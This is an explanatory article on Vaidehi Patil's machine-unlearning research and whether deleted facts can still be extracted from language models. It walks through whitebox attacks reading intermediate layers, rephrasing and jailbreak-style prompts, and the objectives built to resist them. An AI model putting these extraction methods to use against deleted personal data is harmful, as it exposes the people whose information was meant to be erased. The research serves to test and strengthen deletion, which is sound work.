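# Vaidehi Patil on whether sensitive information can be deleted from language models

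## Vaidehi Patil and the case for deleting information from model weights

Vaidehi Patil is a doctoral researcher in computer science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Much of her work is on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen piece of information, without retraining it from scratch. Language models learn many things from their training text that some people would rather they hadn't, such as home addresses, passages from copyrighted books and instructions for making weapons. Developers can usually stop a model from giving these out in ordinary use, but whether they can remove the information itself is a harder question.

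Patil's best-known result comes from *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2024), in which Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used a leading technique to delete facts from a language model and then recovered up to 38% of them. The paper was a spotlight at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Patil and Hase, then a fellow PhD student, contributed equally, and Bansal advised both.

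Patil worked on language technology before she studied deletion. According to her CV of April 2025, she attended the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay from 2017 to 2022, in a programme combining a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering with a master's in AI and data science. Her thesis was on multilingual models for closely related languages. She started her PhD at UNC in August 2022, and her first paper there was about bias in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. She interned at Amazon in 2023 and at Apple in 2024. At Apple she worked on a related problem, the conflict between what a model learned in training and what a document it is given contains.

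Patil's CV says she expects to finish her PhD in May 2027, and Bansal's web page, with news up to July 2026, still lists her as a current student. In the autumn of 2025 she won a Google PhD Fellowship, one of 255 that year. In UNC-Chapel Hill's *2 Tar Heels are 2025 Google PhD fellows* (2025), which also mentions an internship at Google DeepMind, she said she wanted to explore "how large models can reason about privacy and collaborate responsibly". Her recent papers have moved toward these topics. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied leaks that arise when several AI agents each hold a harmless fragment of a secret, and noted that editing and unlearning mostly offer guarantees about a single model. *Playing Along* (2026) is about a dialogue agent that protects information by appearing to cooperate with an attacker while misinforming them. Patil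 presented a poster on it in July 2026, at a Women in Machine Learning event during the ICML conference. She had earlier given invited talks on the deletion paper (September 2024, in the series Deep Learning: Classics and Trends) and on a method for unlearning with less collateral damage (April 2025, at Ploutos).

The bibliography site dblp also lists papers on a bathing-assistance robot and on autonomous vehicles under Patil's name. None of them is on her CV, and they are almost certainly by someone else with the same name.

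### How a model comes to hold sensitive information

A language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Training on a vast amount of text adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Gray and Smith (2025) contrast models with databases in *Technologist Roundtable*, their summary of a July 2025 meeting that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held between machine-learning researchers and data protection regulators. An administrator can find and delete a record in a database because it is stored in a known place, whereas a model has only the patterns that training left behind, spread across its weights.

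Some of those patterns are specific enough for the model to reproduce training text word for word, which researchers call memorization. Patil and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini and co-authors' finding that GPT-J, an openly published model from 2021, memorized at least 1% of its training data. Google DeepMind researchers also found prompts that made an early ChatGPT model output training text verbatim.

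A model can also reveal information that no training document contains. In Gray and Smith's example, one sentence places Lucy at John's house on Saturday, and another places John's house in Washington, DC. A model trained on both may connect them and reveal that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday. Gray and Smith call this latent information, and they call information that appears in the data observable. Latent information complicates every method of removal because there is no single passage to delete.

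On their conference poster, Patil and colleagues defined sensitive information as information that people want deleted for ethical reasons. They listed personal data, copyrighted text, knowledge useful for causing harm, toxic beliefs and outdated facts.

### Suppressing, retraining, unlearning and editing

The easiest remedy is to suppress the information. A developer can put a filter between the model and the user, which leaves the weights unchanged, or train the model further so that it declines to answer certain questions. This training changes the weights, but it targets the model's behaviour and may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

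Retraining is at the other end, and means taking the offending documents out of the training set and building the model again. Specialists call this exact unlearning, and it guarantees that the new model was not trained on the removed data. It is also very expensive, and impractical for handling a stream of individual requests. The guarantee covers only the documents that somebody found and removed, not latent information. As Gray and Smith point out, a model trained entirely on non-copyrighted images may still be able to draw a copyrighted character.

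Machine unlearning usually means adjusting an existing model's weights to approximate the result of retraining, which the roundtable's experts called approximate unlearning. A typical method uses a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Developers use the retain set to preserve that knowledge during the process or to check afterwards that it survived. The hardest part of the retain set is usually the neighborhood data, which are questions close in subject to the deleted material whose answers should stay. Some experts also use "unlearning" to include suppression, so a company that says its model has unlearned something may mean only that the information is suppressed.

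Model editing is a smaller operation, a targeted change to the weights that alters the model's output on one fact. Given the words "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", an unedited GPT-J continues with "Spain"; after the edit, it should not. Researchers built these methods to correct false or outdated facts, and Patil and colleagues adapted them for deletion. They preferred editing to classical unlearning, which aims to cancel the influence of particular training examples, because editing requires only a question and its unwanted answer. With a language model, the problem is often an unwanted answer to a harmless question, and nobody may know which training documents produced it.

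The two differ little in practice. Both change the weights of a trained model and try to leave everything else intact, and neither provides the guarantee that retraining does.

### The argument for going into the weights

When Patil and colleagues wrote the paper, the main way to keep sensitive information out of a model's answers was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses ratings of a model's answers to train it further. They objected that people kept finding adversarial prompts that got past this training. More fundamentally, a model that has learned to decline may still contain the information it withholds. They found it troubling that a model might be able to describe how to make a bioweapon and merely refrain from doing so.

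How much that second point matters depends on who has access to the model. If people can only use it through a company's interface and the safeguards hold, the knowledge inside does no harm. But if the weights are published, anyone can download them, run the model without the developer's filters, and inspect its internal computations for traces of an answer that never reaches the output. The developer can't recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. This seems to be the strongest part of the case, and it applies however well the model has learned to refuse.

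Patil and colleagues also appealed to privacy law. Research on unlearning began largely in response to Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation, which gives people the right to have their data erased. *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an essay on Stanford's AI site, points out that this right suits services that keep user data in a structured form and was not written with machine learning in mind. Patil and colleagues conceded that "deleting" is poorly defined for a language model, and wrote only that they doubted RLHF would satisfy a legal requirement to delete data. Their legal argument therefore depends on how courts and regulators interpret the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary deliberately takes no position on whether personal information "exists within a model".

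Ideal deletion from the weights would address all of these concerns, because neither a clever prompt nor access to the weights could recover the information. The paper's 38% figure shows how far a standard method fell short of that.

Patil and colleagues nonetheless concluded that editing is the most promising approach to deletion, ahead of changing the pretraining and fine-tuning data. They reasoned that sensitive material is hard to find in a training set, and that a developer who removes it must pay for retraining before learning whether the removal worked. The experts at the 2025 roundtable described the same obstacles in more detail. People write a single address in many ways, so the developer has to find every version. A classifier could pick out every passage of the first Harry Potter book, but doing the same for every copyrighted work may not be feasible.

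This supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's conclusion. The cost of retraining is a strong objection to changing the data of a model that already exists, but a much weaker one for a developer who has not started training and can filter the data once, in advance. The paper does not test editing against filtering, so its ranking of the two rests on argument alone, though other groups have since tested filtering directly. Editing also has a drawback, according to Gray and Smith, because information in a model is "tangled up" and unlearning dangerous facts about bioweapons may make the model worse at science generally, or even at essay writing.

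The roundtable's experts agreed that, as of mid-2025, developers were not routinely using retraining or approximate unlearning to remove information, and that most relied on suppression filters. At least one expert objected that users can break through such filters and that it matters what a model stores, which is much the same argument Patil and colleagues make.

### The MUGen workshop

The day after that roundtable, on July 18, 2025, the ICML 2025 Workshop on Machine Unlearning for Generative AI (MUGen) took place in Vancouver, with Patil as lead organizer. Its website describes the problem in terms close to those of the 2024 paper, stating that RLHF only suppresses outputs and that attackers can recover data that developers believed they had erased. The other organizers included Bansal; Mantas Mazeika, Will Hodgkins and Steven Basart of the Center for AI Safety; Katherine Lee of Google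 DeepMind; Yang Liu of the University of California, Santa Cruz; and Bo Li of the University of Chicago.

In the call for papers, the organizers asked for ways to formulate the problem, standardized tests of whether unlearning is robust, and theory that applies at the scale of large models. They also wanted unlearning that withstands fine-tuning attacks, since deleted information can return after a small amount of further training, an effect known as relearning. Other topics were benchmarks, provable guarantees and the removal of copyrighted, personal or hazardous material from models of text and images.

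In the invited talks, Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind discussed what makes unlearning algorithms fail, and Sijia Liu of Michigan State University discussed the opportunities and limitations of unlearning in language models. Carlini, by then at Anthropic, gave a talk called "Adversarial ML: harder than ever". In "Beyond Retain and Forget Sets", Hase questioned the usual set-up and treated unlearning as rational belief revision. The three contributed talks covered removing a speaker's identity from a text-to-speech system, forgetting whole distributions instead of individual samples, and detecting from a model's outputs that it has been made to unlearn something. Carlini and Triantafillou closed the day on a panel with Amy Cyphert of West Virginia University and A. Feder Cooper of Microsoft Research, who had also attended the roundtable.

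### When a deleted fact counts as leaked

Without a guarantee, a claim of deletion is only as good as the test behind it, and a test needs a definition of failure. Patil and colleagues borrowed theirs from computer security. An attacker has a question $Q$ and wants the sensitive answer $A$. The attacker runs some procedure on the model and collects a set $C$ of candidate answers. The size of that set, $B$, is the attack budget, and the attack succeeds if $A$ is anywhere in $C$. Over $N$ deleted facts, with $y_i$ the true answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ the candidates collected for it, the success rate is

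$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

where $M$ is the model and the term inside the sum is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

The authors considered two kinds of attacker. A blackbox attacker can only send inputs and read the model's sampled outputs. A whitebox attacker has the weights and architecture, so they can run the model and read its hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds at each intermediate layer while processing an input. Anyone has whitebox access to a model with published weights. Neither attacker needs to know the training passage in which the secret appeared, although some earlier extraction attacks assumed that knowledge.

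Unusually, the attacker is allowed more than one guess. The authors described three situations in which an attacker with a list of 20 candidates hardly needs to know which one is right, answering the fair objection that such a list is not yet a leak. In the first, the attacker can check the candidates, as when someone trying to break into an account enters one password after another until one works. In the second, the attacker doesn't need to check because acting on all the candidates takes little effort. A harasser with several possible email addresses for a victim can write to every one.

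In the third situation, the "attacker" is the person whose data it is, or a regulator, who already knows the right answer and wants to check whether it can still be extracted from the model. If someone asked a company to delete their phone number and then found it among ten numbers extracted from the model, they would be unlikely to accept that the company had done what they asked.

The phone number is a persuasive example partly because it is almost impossible to guess by luck. Twenty random ten-digit numbers would include the right one about once in 500 million attempts, so a hit would be near-certain evidence that the model still held it. But twenty sensible guesses at the country a university is in would often include the right one, even from someone who had never used the model. The facts in the paper's experiments are closer to the university example, since the authors used only answers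 a single token long (a token is a word or a piece of one), such as "Spain". A given success rate at $B = 20$ is therefore weaker evidence of surviving knowledge for these facts than it would be for phone numbers.

A low success rate isn't enough either, because a developer could get one by wrecking the model. Patil and colleagues wrote the full goal as finding an edited model $M^*$ that minimizes

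$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(M^*) + \lambda\,\text{Damage}(M^*, M)$$

where $M$ is now the model before the edit, Damage measures how much other knowledge the edit destroyed, and $\lambda$ sets how much that loss matters. They never settled on a value for $\lambda$, since the right trade-off depends on what the model is for. Instead they reported attack success alongside the change in the model's accuracy on other questions, both random ones and close neighbors of the deleted fact.

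## Recovering deleted facts from text models and defending against it

Patil and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and took their facts from two public datasets. CounterFact contains statements for a model to complete, along with closely related statements, and zsRE contains short questions and answers based on Wikipedia. They kept only facts that GPT-J answered correctly before the edit, since deletion can't be tested on a fact the model doesn't contain. The answer also had to be a single token with a probability of at least 2% before the edit. This left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. They deleted the facts one at a time because, as they explained in the paper's first version (2023), even one fact was difficult to delete fully.

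They made the deletions with two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a block of weights in one layer as a lookup table from subjects to facts about them, and gives one subject a new entry while changing the others as little as possible. Meng, Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). It spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

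Either method needs an objective that specifies how the edited model should respond to the question. The standard one, which the paper calls Empty Response, raises the probability of a meaningless reply, the word "dummy". This worked very well by the usual measures. With ROME on CounterFact, the edit achieved 99.6% of the possible increase in that reply's probability, and accuracy on random other facts fell by about half a percentage point.

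### Reading the answer from intermediate layers

GPT-J has 28 layers, and each adds something to the hidden state from the previous layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *interpreting GPT* that one can apply the same matrix to the hidden state of any earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, but a good guess usually formed somewhere in the middle and the later layers refined it. This technique is called the logit lens because the scores are known as logits. It works because each layer adjusts the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the final layer's matrix can often produce meaningful scores from earlier states too.

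Patil and colleagues suspected that an edit might remove an answer from a model's final output but leave it visible in earlier layers. In their example, an edit deletes "Spain" as the completion of "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in". The edited model's four most probable next tokens are "the", "a", "Madrid" and "one", but at one intermediate layer the logit lens gives "Madrid", "Spain", "Catalonia" and "Barcelona".

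The Head Projection attack collects these intermediate guesses. The attacker runs the edited model on the original question, applies the lens at a chosen set of layers $L$, and pools the $k$ most probable tokens from each:

$$C = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\left(D^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $D^{(\ell)}$ is the probability distribution that the lens gives at layer $\ell$. The best settings for GPT-J on a separate set of 100 facts were the top 4 tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, for a budget of $B = 4 \times 5 = 20$. The same token often appears at several layers, so the attacker may have fewer than 20 different guesses.

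The Probability Delta attack uses the same lens but looks at how probabilities change between layers. If "Spain" is prominent in the middle of the model and gone by the end, its probability must have risen sharply and then fallen. The attacker therefore ranks tokens by the size of the change from one layer to the next:

$$C = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\left(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\right) \cup \text{bottom-}k\left(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\right)$$

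This ranking runs from the biggest rises to the biggest falls. On GPT-J, the rises alone were enough, and the tuned attack took the top two from each of ten layers.

### Asking the question another way

Input Rephrasing is the blackbox attack. Editing methods work on a particular wording of a question and carry over imperfectly to other wordings, so the attacker rewords the prompt, for example as "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of", and samples the model's answers. The attack used four paraphrases with five samples each, again making 20 candidates.

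The way they produced the paraphrases gave the attacker some help. They fed the whole sentence, including the answer, to an existing paraphrasing model, kept the versions that still ended with the answer, and then removed the answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't do this, so the attack as they ran it suits a data owner checking on a deletion better than someone trying to steal the information. A thief could write paraphrases by hand, and these would probably work about as well, but they didn't test that.

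### How much the attacks recovered

When ROME deleted facts from CounterFact using the Empty Response objective, Head Projection recovered 37% of them, Probability Delta 38% and Input Rephrasing 29%, each with a budget of $B = 20$ guesses. With a single guess, Probability Delta succeeded 18% of the time. Budgets above 20 added little.

The choice of empty reply mattered too. With "I don't know" instead of "dummy", the whitebox attacks succeeded about 55% of the time. This is a little worrying, since "I don't know" is much closer to what a developer would want a model to answer.

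In an experiment in the paper's appendix, one of the objectives had no measurable effect on GPT-J when used with another editing method, constrained finetuning. On this practically unedited model, Head Projection found the answer 99% of the time and Input Rephrasing 76%. By comparison, ROME made most of the facts unreachable by these attacks but left a large minority exposed.

There is no comparable figure for a model that never learned the fact, though the attacks could still succeed on such a model through lucky guesses or inference. A model that knows Madrid is in Spain can infer the country of a university with "Madrid" in its name, and a good edit should leave the knowledge about Madrid intact. Some of the 38% may be answers that GPT-J inferred this way, without using any stored record of the deleted fact.

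MEMIT did much worse. With Empty Response on zsRE, Head Projection recovered 89% of the facts, the highest rate the authors emphasized. They suggested that spreading an edit across layers might make it easier to attack, but also that MEMIT's edits may have been weaker. Their results give some support to the second explanation, because this edit achieved 91% of the possible change in probability and ROME's achieved 99.8%.

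In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why an answer can survive in the middle of the model, based on edits that replace a true answer with a false one. They trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, then tested it on edits not used in training. On GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the weights reversed 82% of ROME's edits, meaning that the model again preferred the original answer. The mask also reversed 79% on Llama-3.2 and 68% on Qwen2.5, both newer models. They concluded that ROME and MEMIT insert an exaggerated signal that later layers attend to at the expense of the original fact, which remains in place.

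This fits a result in the 2024 paper. When Patil and colleagues used ROME to insert a false answer on CounterFact, whitebox attacks recovered the true one more than 99% of the time, about as often as from the unedited model. This fits less well with objectives that directly lower the probability of the true answer, which Holmov and colleagues didn't test. An attacker with the weights also may not need to know which fact to look for. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that infers the inserted answer from the edited weights alone, and another that restores the original outputs without access to the original model.

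### Six objectives for deletion

In the paper a "defense" is an objective for the editor to pursue, and the authors compared three existing ones with three of their own. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the sensitive answer and $p(y \mid x; M)$ for the probability that model $M$ gives that answer. The existing objectives act only on the model's final output:

- Fact Erasure minimizes $p(y \mid x; M)$.
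- Empty Response maximizes $p(d \mid x; M)$, where $d$ is the empty reply.
- Error Injection maximizes $p(y^* \mid x; M)$, where $y^*$ is a false answer. The authors included it for comparison, since nobody wants a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions.

Their two whitebox defenses extend the deletion to the intermediate layers. The Head Projection defense pushes the answer out of the top $k$ tokens at every layer in a set $L$, by minimizing

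$$\frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \max\left(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\right)$$

where $D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the answer's probability under the lens, $D^{(\ell)}_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th ranked token, and $m$ is a safety margin. A layer's term falls to zero once the answer is at least $m$ below the $k$-th token, and after that the editor has no reason to push it any lower.

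The Max-Entropy defense does not single out the answer. It makes the whole distribution at each layer as flat as possible, by maximizing the average entropy

$$-\frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \sum_{y \in V} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

over the vocabulary $V$. In a flat distribution no token stands out, and none can rise or fall sharply between layers.

The Input Rephrasing defense is the counterpart for blackbox attacks. It applies Fact Erasure to the original question and five paraphrases together.

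The table gives results for GPT-J with ROME on CounterFact. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates at $B = 20$, and the last is the loss of accuracy on neighborhood data, in percentage points.

| Objective | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing | Neighborhood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
| Empty Response | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
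| Error Injection | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 |
| Head Projection defense | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 |
| Max-Entropy defense | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| Input Rephrasing defense | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 |

Max-Entropy was clearly the best defense against whitebox attacks, reducing the success rate of the Probability Delta attack to 2.4%, compared with 37.7% under Empty Response. The Head Projection defense stopped the attack it was built for but was much less effective against Probability Delta, presumably because an answer's probability can rise noticeably from one layer to the next even if the answer stays out of the top few tokens.

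The authors say the fall to 2.4% came "without further damaging model knowledge". That is true compared with Fact Erasure, but not with Empty Response, which produced the 38% figure. Moving from Empty Response to Max-Entropy raised the loss on neighborhood data from 3.8 points to 6.3.

A more basic doubt is that both whitebox attacks read the hidden states through the logit lens, and Max-Entropy trains the model to make the logit lens show nothing. Patil and colleagues count Probability Delta as an "unforeseen" attack because they hadn't designed the defense against it, but it also uses the logit lens. The logit lens is known to miss information. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that it failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) adds that unlearning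 can change how intermediate layers represent information, so that the final layer's matrix no longer decodes it even though the association is still there. A success rate of 2.4% therefore shows only that the logit lens rarely finds the answer, and the model may still contain it.

Stronger methods have recovered more from other unlearned models. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decoder on the hidden states at each layer and recovered answers that the models no longer gave. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party, one unlearned model answered 2004, but the decoder at an intermediate layer produced the correct year, 2005. These decoders can also generate answers longer than one token. However, the attacker needs to know more, because the decoders are trained on some of the deleted questions and answers, though they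 were tested on others. The most useful missing experiment seems to be testing such a decoder on a model edited with Max-Entropy, which neither study did.

### Why training on paraphrases failed

Neither whitebox defense helped against the Input Rephrasing attack, which still succeeded about 28% of the time. Surprisingly, the defense designed for this attack also failed, and the attack succeeded 29% of the time. Patil and colleagues found that this defense worked when the attacker used the same six paraphrases as the edit, but failed when the wording differed even slightly.

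This is compatible with ROME's strong results on paraphrases. Meng and colleagues found that after an edit to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 99% of reworded prompts. But the attacker only needs the old answer to appear once in 20 samples, which can happen even when the new answer is more probable. If every deleted fact had a 1.7% chance of appearing in each independent sample, 20 samples would recover 29% of them. Some facts are surely much easier to recover than others, but the calculation shows that the attack can work even when the old answer has a low probability.

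Prompts that emphasize the key words of a question exploit this more efficiently than repeated sampling. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), such prompts needed only the model's single most likely output to recover about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as random sampling did.

More aggressive edits reduced the leak but also damaged other knowledge. Patil and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighborhood data. The closest match in their detailed results is constrained finetuning with the Input Rephrasing defense, which cut the blackbox attack's success rate to 13% and lowered accuracy on neighborhood data by 27 points. Fact Erasure with the same editor did equal damage and still leaked 29% of the time, so paraphrases can help when the editor is aggressive enough. If the same pattern held for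 personal data, deleting one person's address this way would cause the model to answer about 27 fewer of every 100 closely related questions correctly. In their slides, Patil and colleagues describe the blackbox defense as a combination of paraphrase and adversarial robustness, both of which are much broader problems than deletion.

### Other editors, models and kinds of information

Max-Entropy's success also depends heavily on the setting. The next table shows its results in other settings and repeats the GPT-J and ROME result on CounterFact for comparison.

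| Model, editor and dataset | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 2.9% | 2.4% | 18.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 34.2% | 39.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 39.9% | 38.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 6.3% | 41.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 21.9% | 61.3% | 18.1% |
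| Llama-2, ROME, CounterFact | 3.1% | 4.6% | 52.9% |

With MEMIT on GPT-J, Max-Entropy was only slightly better than Fact Erasure. With ROME on GPT2-XL, the Probability Delta attack succeeded 41% of the time against Max-Entropy, compared with 34% against Empty Response. The paper lists the same two whitebox scores for Max-Entropy and Head Projection here, which may be a copying error. But Probability Delta succeeded even more often against Max-Entropy with MEMIT on the same model, so the evidence for this weakness doesn't depend on the ROME result alone.

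Llama-2 shows the opposite pattern. The whitebox defense worked, but rephrasing recovered more than half of the deleted facts. ROME itself worked less well on this model, and Max-Entropy lowered accuracy on neighborhood data by 17 points even after the authors adjusted the settings.

The weakness with MEMIT matters a lot in practice because MEMIT is the editor built for large numbers of deletions. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, 97% took effect. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left only 21% in effect and nearly destroyed the model's accuracy on unrelated facts. The strongest defense in the 2024 paper therefore works best with an editor that can't handle nearly this many edits. A stronger MEMIT edit might narrow the gap, but Patil and colleagues didn't measure its side effects.

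People also usually want more than a single fact removed. Someone who asks a company to delete their data will probably want their address, employer and phone number all deleted. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) argues that existing editing methods fall short at this because they treat each prompt about a person independently. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing a model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Similarly, an edit that stops a model from completing "Jane's number is" could leave it able to name Jane when given the number, and none of the three attacks tests for this.

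Patil and colleagues chose short public facts because it is easy to check whether a one-token answer is among the candidates. It is unclear which way this biases the results. A public fact probably appears in many training documents and follows from other things the model knows, so it may be harder to remove than a phone number that appeared once. But an attacker reading a long answer through the lens must get every token right, and instructions for making a weapon have no single answer to look for. The three models are also old, and the newest, Llama-2, is from 2023. Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that ROME and MEMIT still suppress facts without erasing them in somewhat newer models, but they didn't test the Max-Entropy defense on those models.

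## Deleting from image-and-text models and limiting damage to other knowledge

The 2024 experiments used only text models and deleted one fact at a time. Patil and her co-authors have since studied deletion from a model that takes pictures as well as text, which gives an attacker more ways to ask for the deleted information. In another study, they deleted several hundred related facts together and tried to preserve what the model knows about similar subjects.

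### A dataset of pictures and questions

Multimodal models can reveal things that nobody could ask a text model about, such as the address of a house in an uploaded photo. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2025) introduces a dataset called UnLOK-VQA to test whether deletion survives such questions. It has 500 items, each with a picture, a question about it and a one-token answer, taken from OK-VQA, an existing dataset whose questions are meant to require knowledge from outside the picture.

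They then used other AI models to produce variants of each item, rephrased ones for the attacks and neighborhood ones for measuring damage.

| | Rephrased (same answer) | Neighborhood (different answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Added noise; one irrelevant object replaced; a new picture generated from a description of the original | A new picture with a different answer, either unlike the original or similar to it |
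| Questions | An irrelevant opening phrase; a paraphrase; a jailbreak prompt | Questions about something else in the same picture, about four per item |

In one item, the picture shows a cat in a suitcase, and the question is what issues someone would have bringing the suitcase on a plane. The answer is "Cat". The jailbreak version begins with a statement that the model is an AI with vast knowledge about suitcases. One of the neighborhood questions is what the cat is doing.

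Annotators accepted about 75% of the automatically generated rephrased variants and 66% of the neighborhood ones. The authors then removed bad variants by hand, and annotators accepted over 90% in a second check.

The suitcase item also shows a problem with the dataset, which is meant to test the deletion of knowledge learned in pretraining. The cat is visible in the picture, so a model that can recognize cats may be able to answer without any stored fact about suitcases. The same is true of another item, which asks what kind of habitat a picture shows (a forest). A home address is different, since a photo of the house usually doesn't contain it. Some of the attacks below may therefore have succeeded because the answer was visible in the picture, though it's unclear how many.

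### Attacks with altered pictures and questions

The authors tested LLaVA-v1.5, which joins an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. They deleted each fact by fine-tuning a single layer of the language model with LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains a small addition to the existing weights. They kept the budget of $B = 20$ guesses and reused the objectives and attacks from the text study. The table gives success rates for the version with 7 billion weights. The last column gives the loss of accuracy on neighborhood images, in percentage points.

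| Objective | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Altered image | Altered question | Both altered | Neighborhood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 30.0% | 29.6% | 32.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% | 5.9 |
| Empty Response | 77.7% | 93.0% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 78.9% | 5.9 |
| Max-Entropy defense | 18.5% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 40.2% | 43.1% | 12.0 |
| Head Projection defense | 3.6% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 0.7 |
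| Input Rephrasing defense | 15.9% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 23.7% | 32.2% | 6.6 |

Against Fact Erasure, which the authors treat as the baseline, attacks succeeded 32% of the time with an altered image, 39% with an altered question and 45.5% with both. They conclude that combining the two makes a stronger attack. This is plausible, but the paper gives two different figures for what seems to be the same test. In a separate breakdown by difficulty, the success rate for the altered question alone is 46.3%, which would be slightly higher than for altering both. Against the Head Projection defense, altering both is more effective on either set of figures.

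As in the text study, the attacker had some help. To make the most heavily altered pictures, the researchers gave an image generator the question and its correct answer and asked for a picture that fitted both. A real attacker would have to look for other photos of the same subject.

The Head Projection defense, which pushes the answer out of the top guesses at intermediate layers, was clearly the best. It cut the attack success rate with both image and text altered to 15.7% and did the least damage to neighborhood images. On GPT-J, the Max-Entropy defense, which flattens those guesses, was stronger than Head Projection. Here it barely improved on Fact Erasure against blackbox attacks and did twice the damage. One possible reason is that its edits were weaker, achieving 88% of the possible reduction in the answer's probability, compared with 99.9% for Head Projection. The authors also mention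 that Head Projection is more sensitive to its settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how well they tuned each defense.

Training on rephrasings, which had failed in the text study, helped in this one. Adding them to Fact Erasure lowered the success rate of the altered-question attack from 39.0% to 23.7%, even though the defense used only questions with an irrelevant opening phrase and the attack used jailbreak prompts. Training on altered images worked only when the attacker's images were of the same kind. The two studies differ in the editing method, the model and the questions, so it's hard to tell which of these explains why rephrasings helped only in the second. A single jailbreak template is also a fairly weak test. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) used four adversarial versions of each question, one of which ends with "Sure, the answer is:",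 as one of its three blackbox attacks.

Further training on unrelated data made deleted answers easier to recover. With Fact Erasure, it raised the Head Projection attack's success rate from 30.0% to 41.2%, and the rate rose for every other objective too. The size of the increase for the Head Projection defense is unclear. The rate was 3.6% before the extra training, but the main results give 12.1% afterward and a later table gives 5.2%. If 12.1% is right, a developer making a routine update could accidentally more than triple the attack's success rate against the best defense, whereas the problem is minor if 5.2% is right.

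Patil and colleagues also tried editing the projector instead of the language model. This worked far worse: altering both the image and the question afterward recovered 57.3% of the answers. They suggest that the information may be stored mostly in the language model's layers. But an earlier study led by Hase, which they cite to explain their choice of layer, found that knowing where a fact is stored doesn't necessarily help decide where to edit, so the success of an edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

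### Do larger models resist better?

The authors found that LLaVA-v1.5 with 13 billion weights leaked less after deletion than the version with 7 billion, and they suggest that scaling models up could make deletion more robust. The evidence is thin because they tested only two sizes of one model, with one objective (Fact Erasure) and two attacks. They left out the Head Projection defense because its sensitivity to settings would have complicated the comparison. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether size helps the defense a developer would want to use.

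In the text study, rephrasing attacks against the Max-Entropy defense recovered the fewest facts from GPT2-XL, the smallest of the three models tested. If anything, this is evidence against the claim for blackbox attacks, but it doesn't refute it because the models differ in much more than size.

### Why some forget sets do more damage

Deleting a single fact from LLaVA did fairly little damage to other knowledge. A developer is more likely to have many facts to delete, and unlearning them together can do much more damage. In February 2025, Patil, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Bansal released UPCORE (Utility-Preserving Coreset Selection), a method for limiting this damage. The paper seems to have remained a preprint. dblp listed it only as a preprint in November 2025, and ML Anthology's list of Patil's papers at machine-learning venues, *Patil, Vaidehi*, did not include it as of July 2026.

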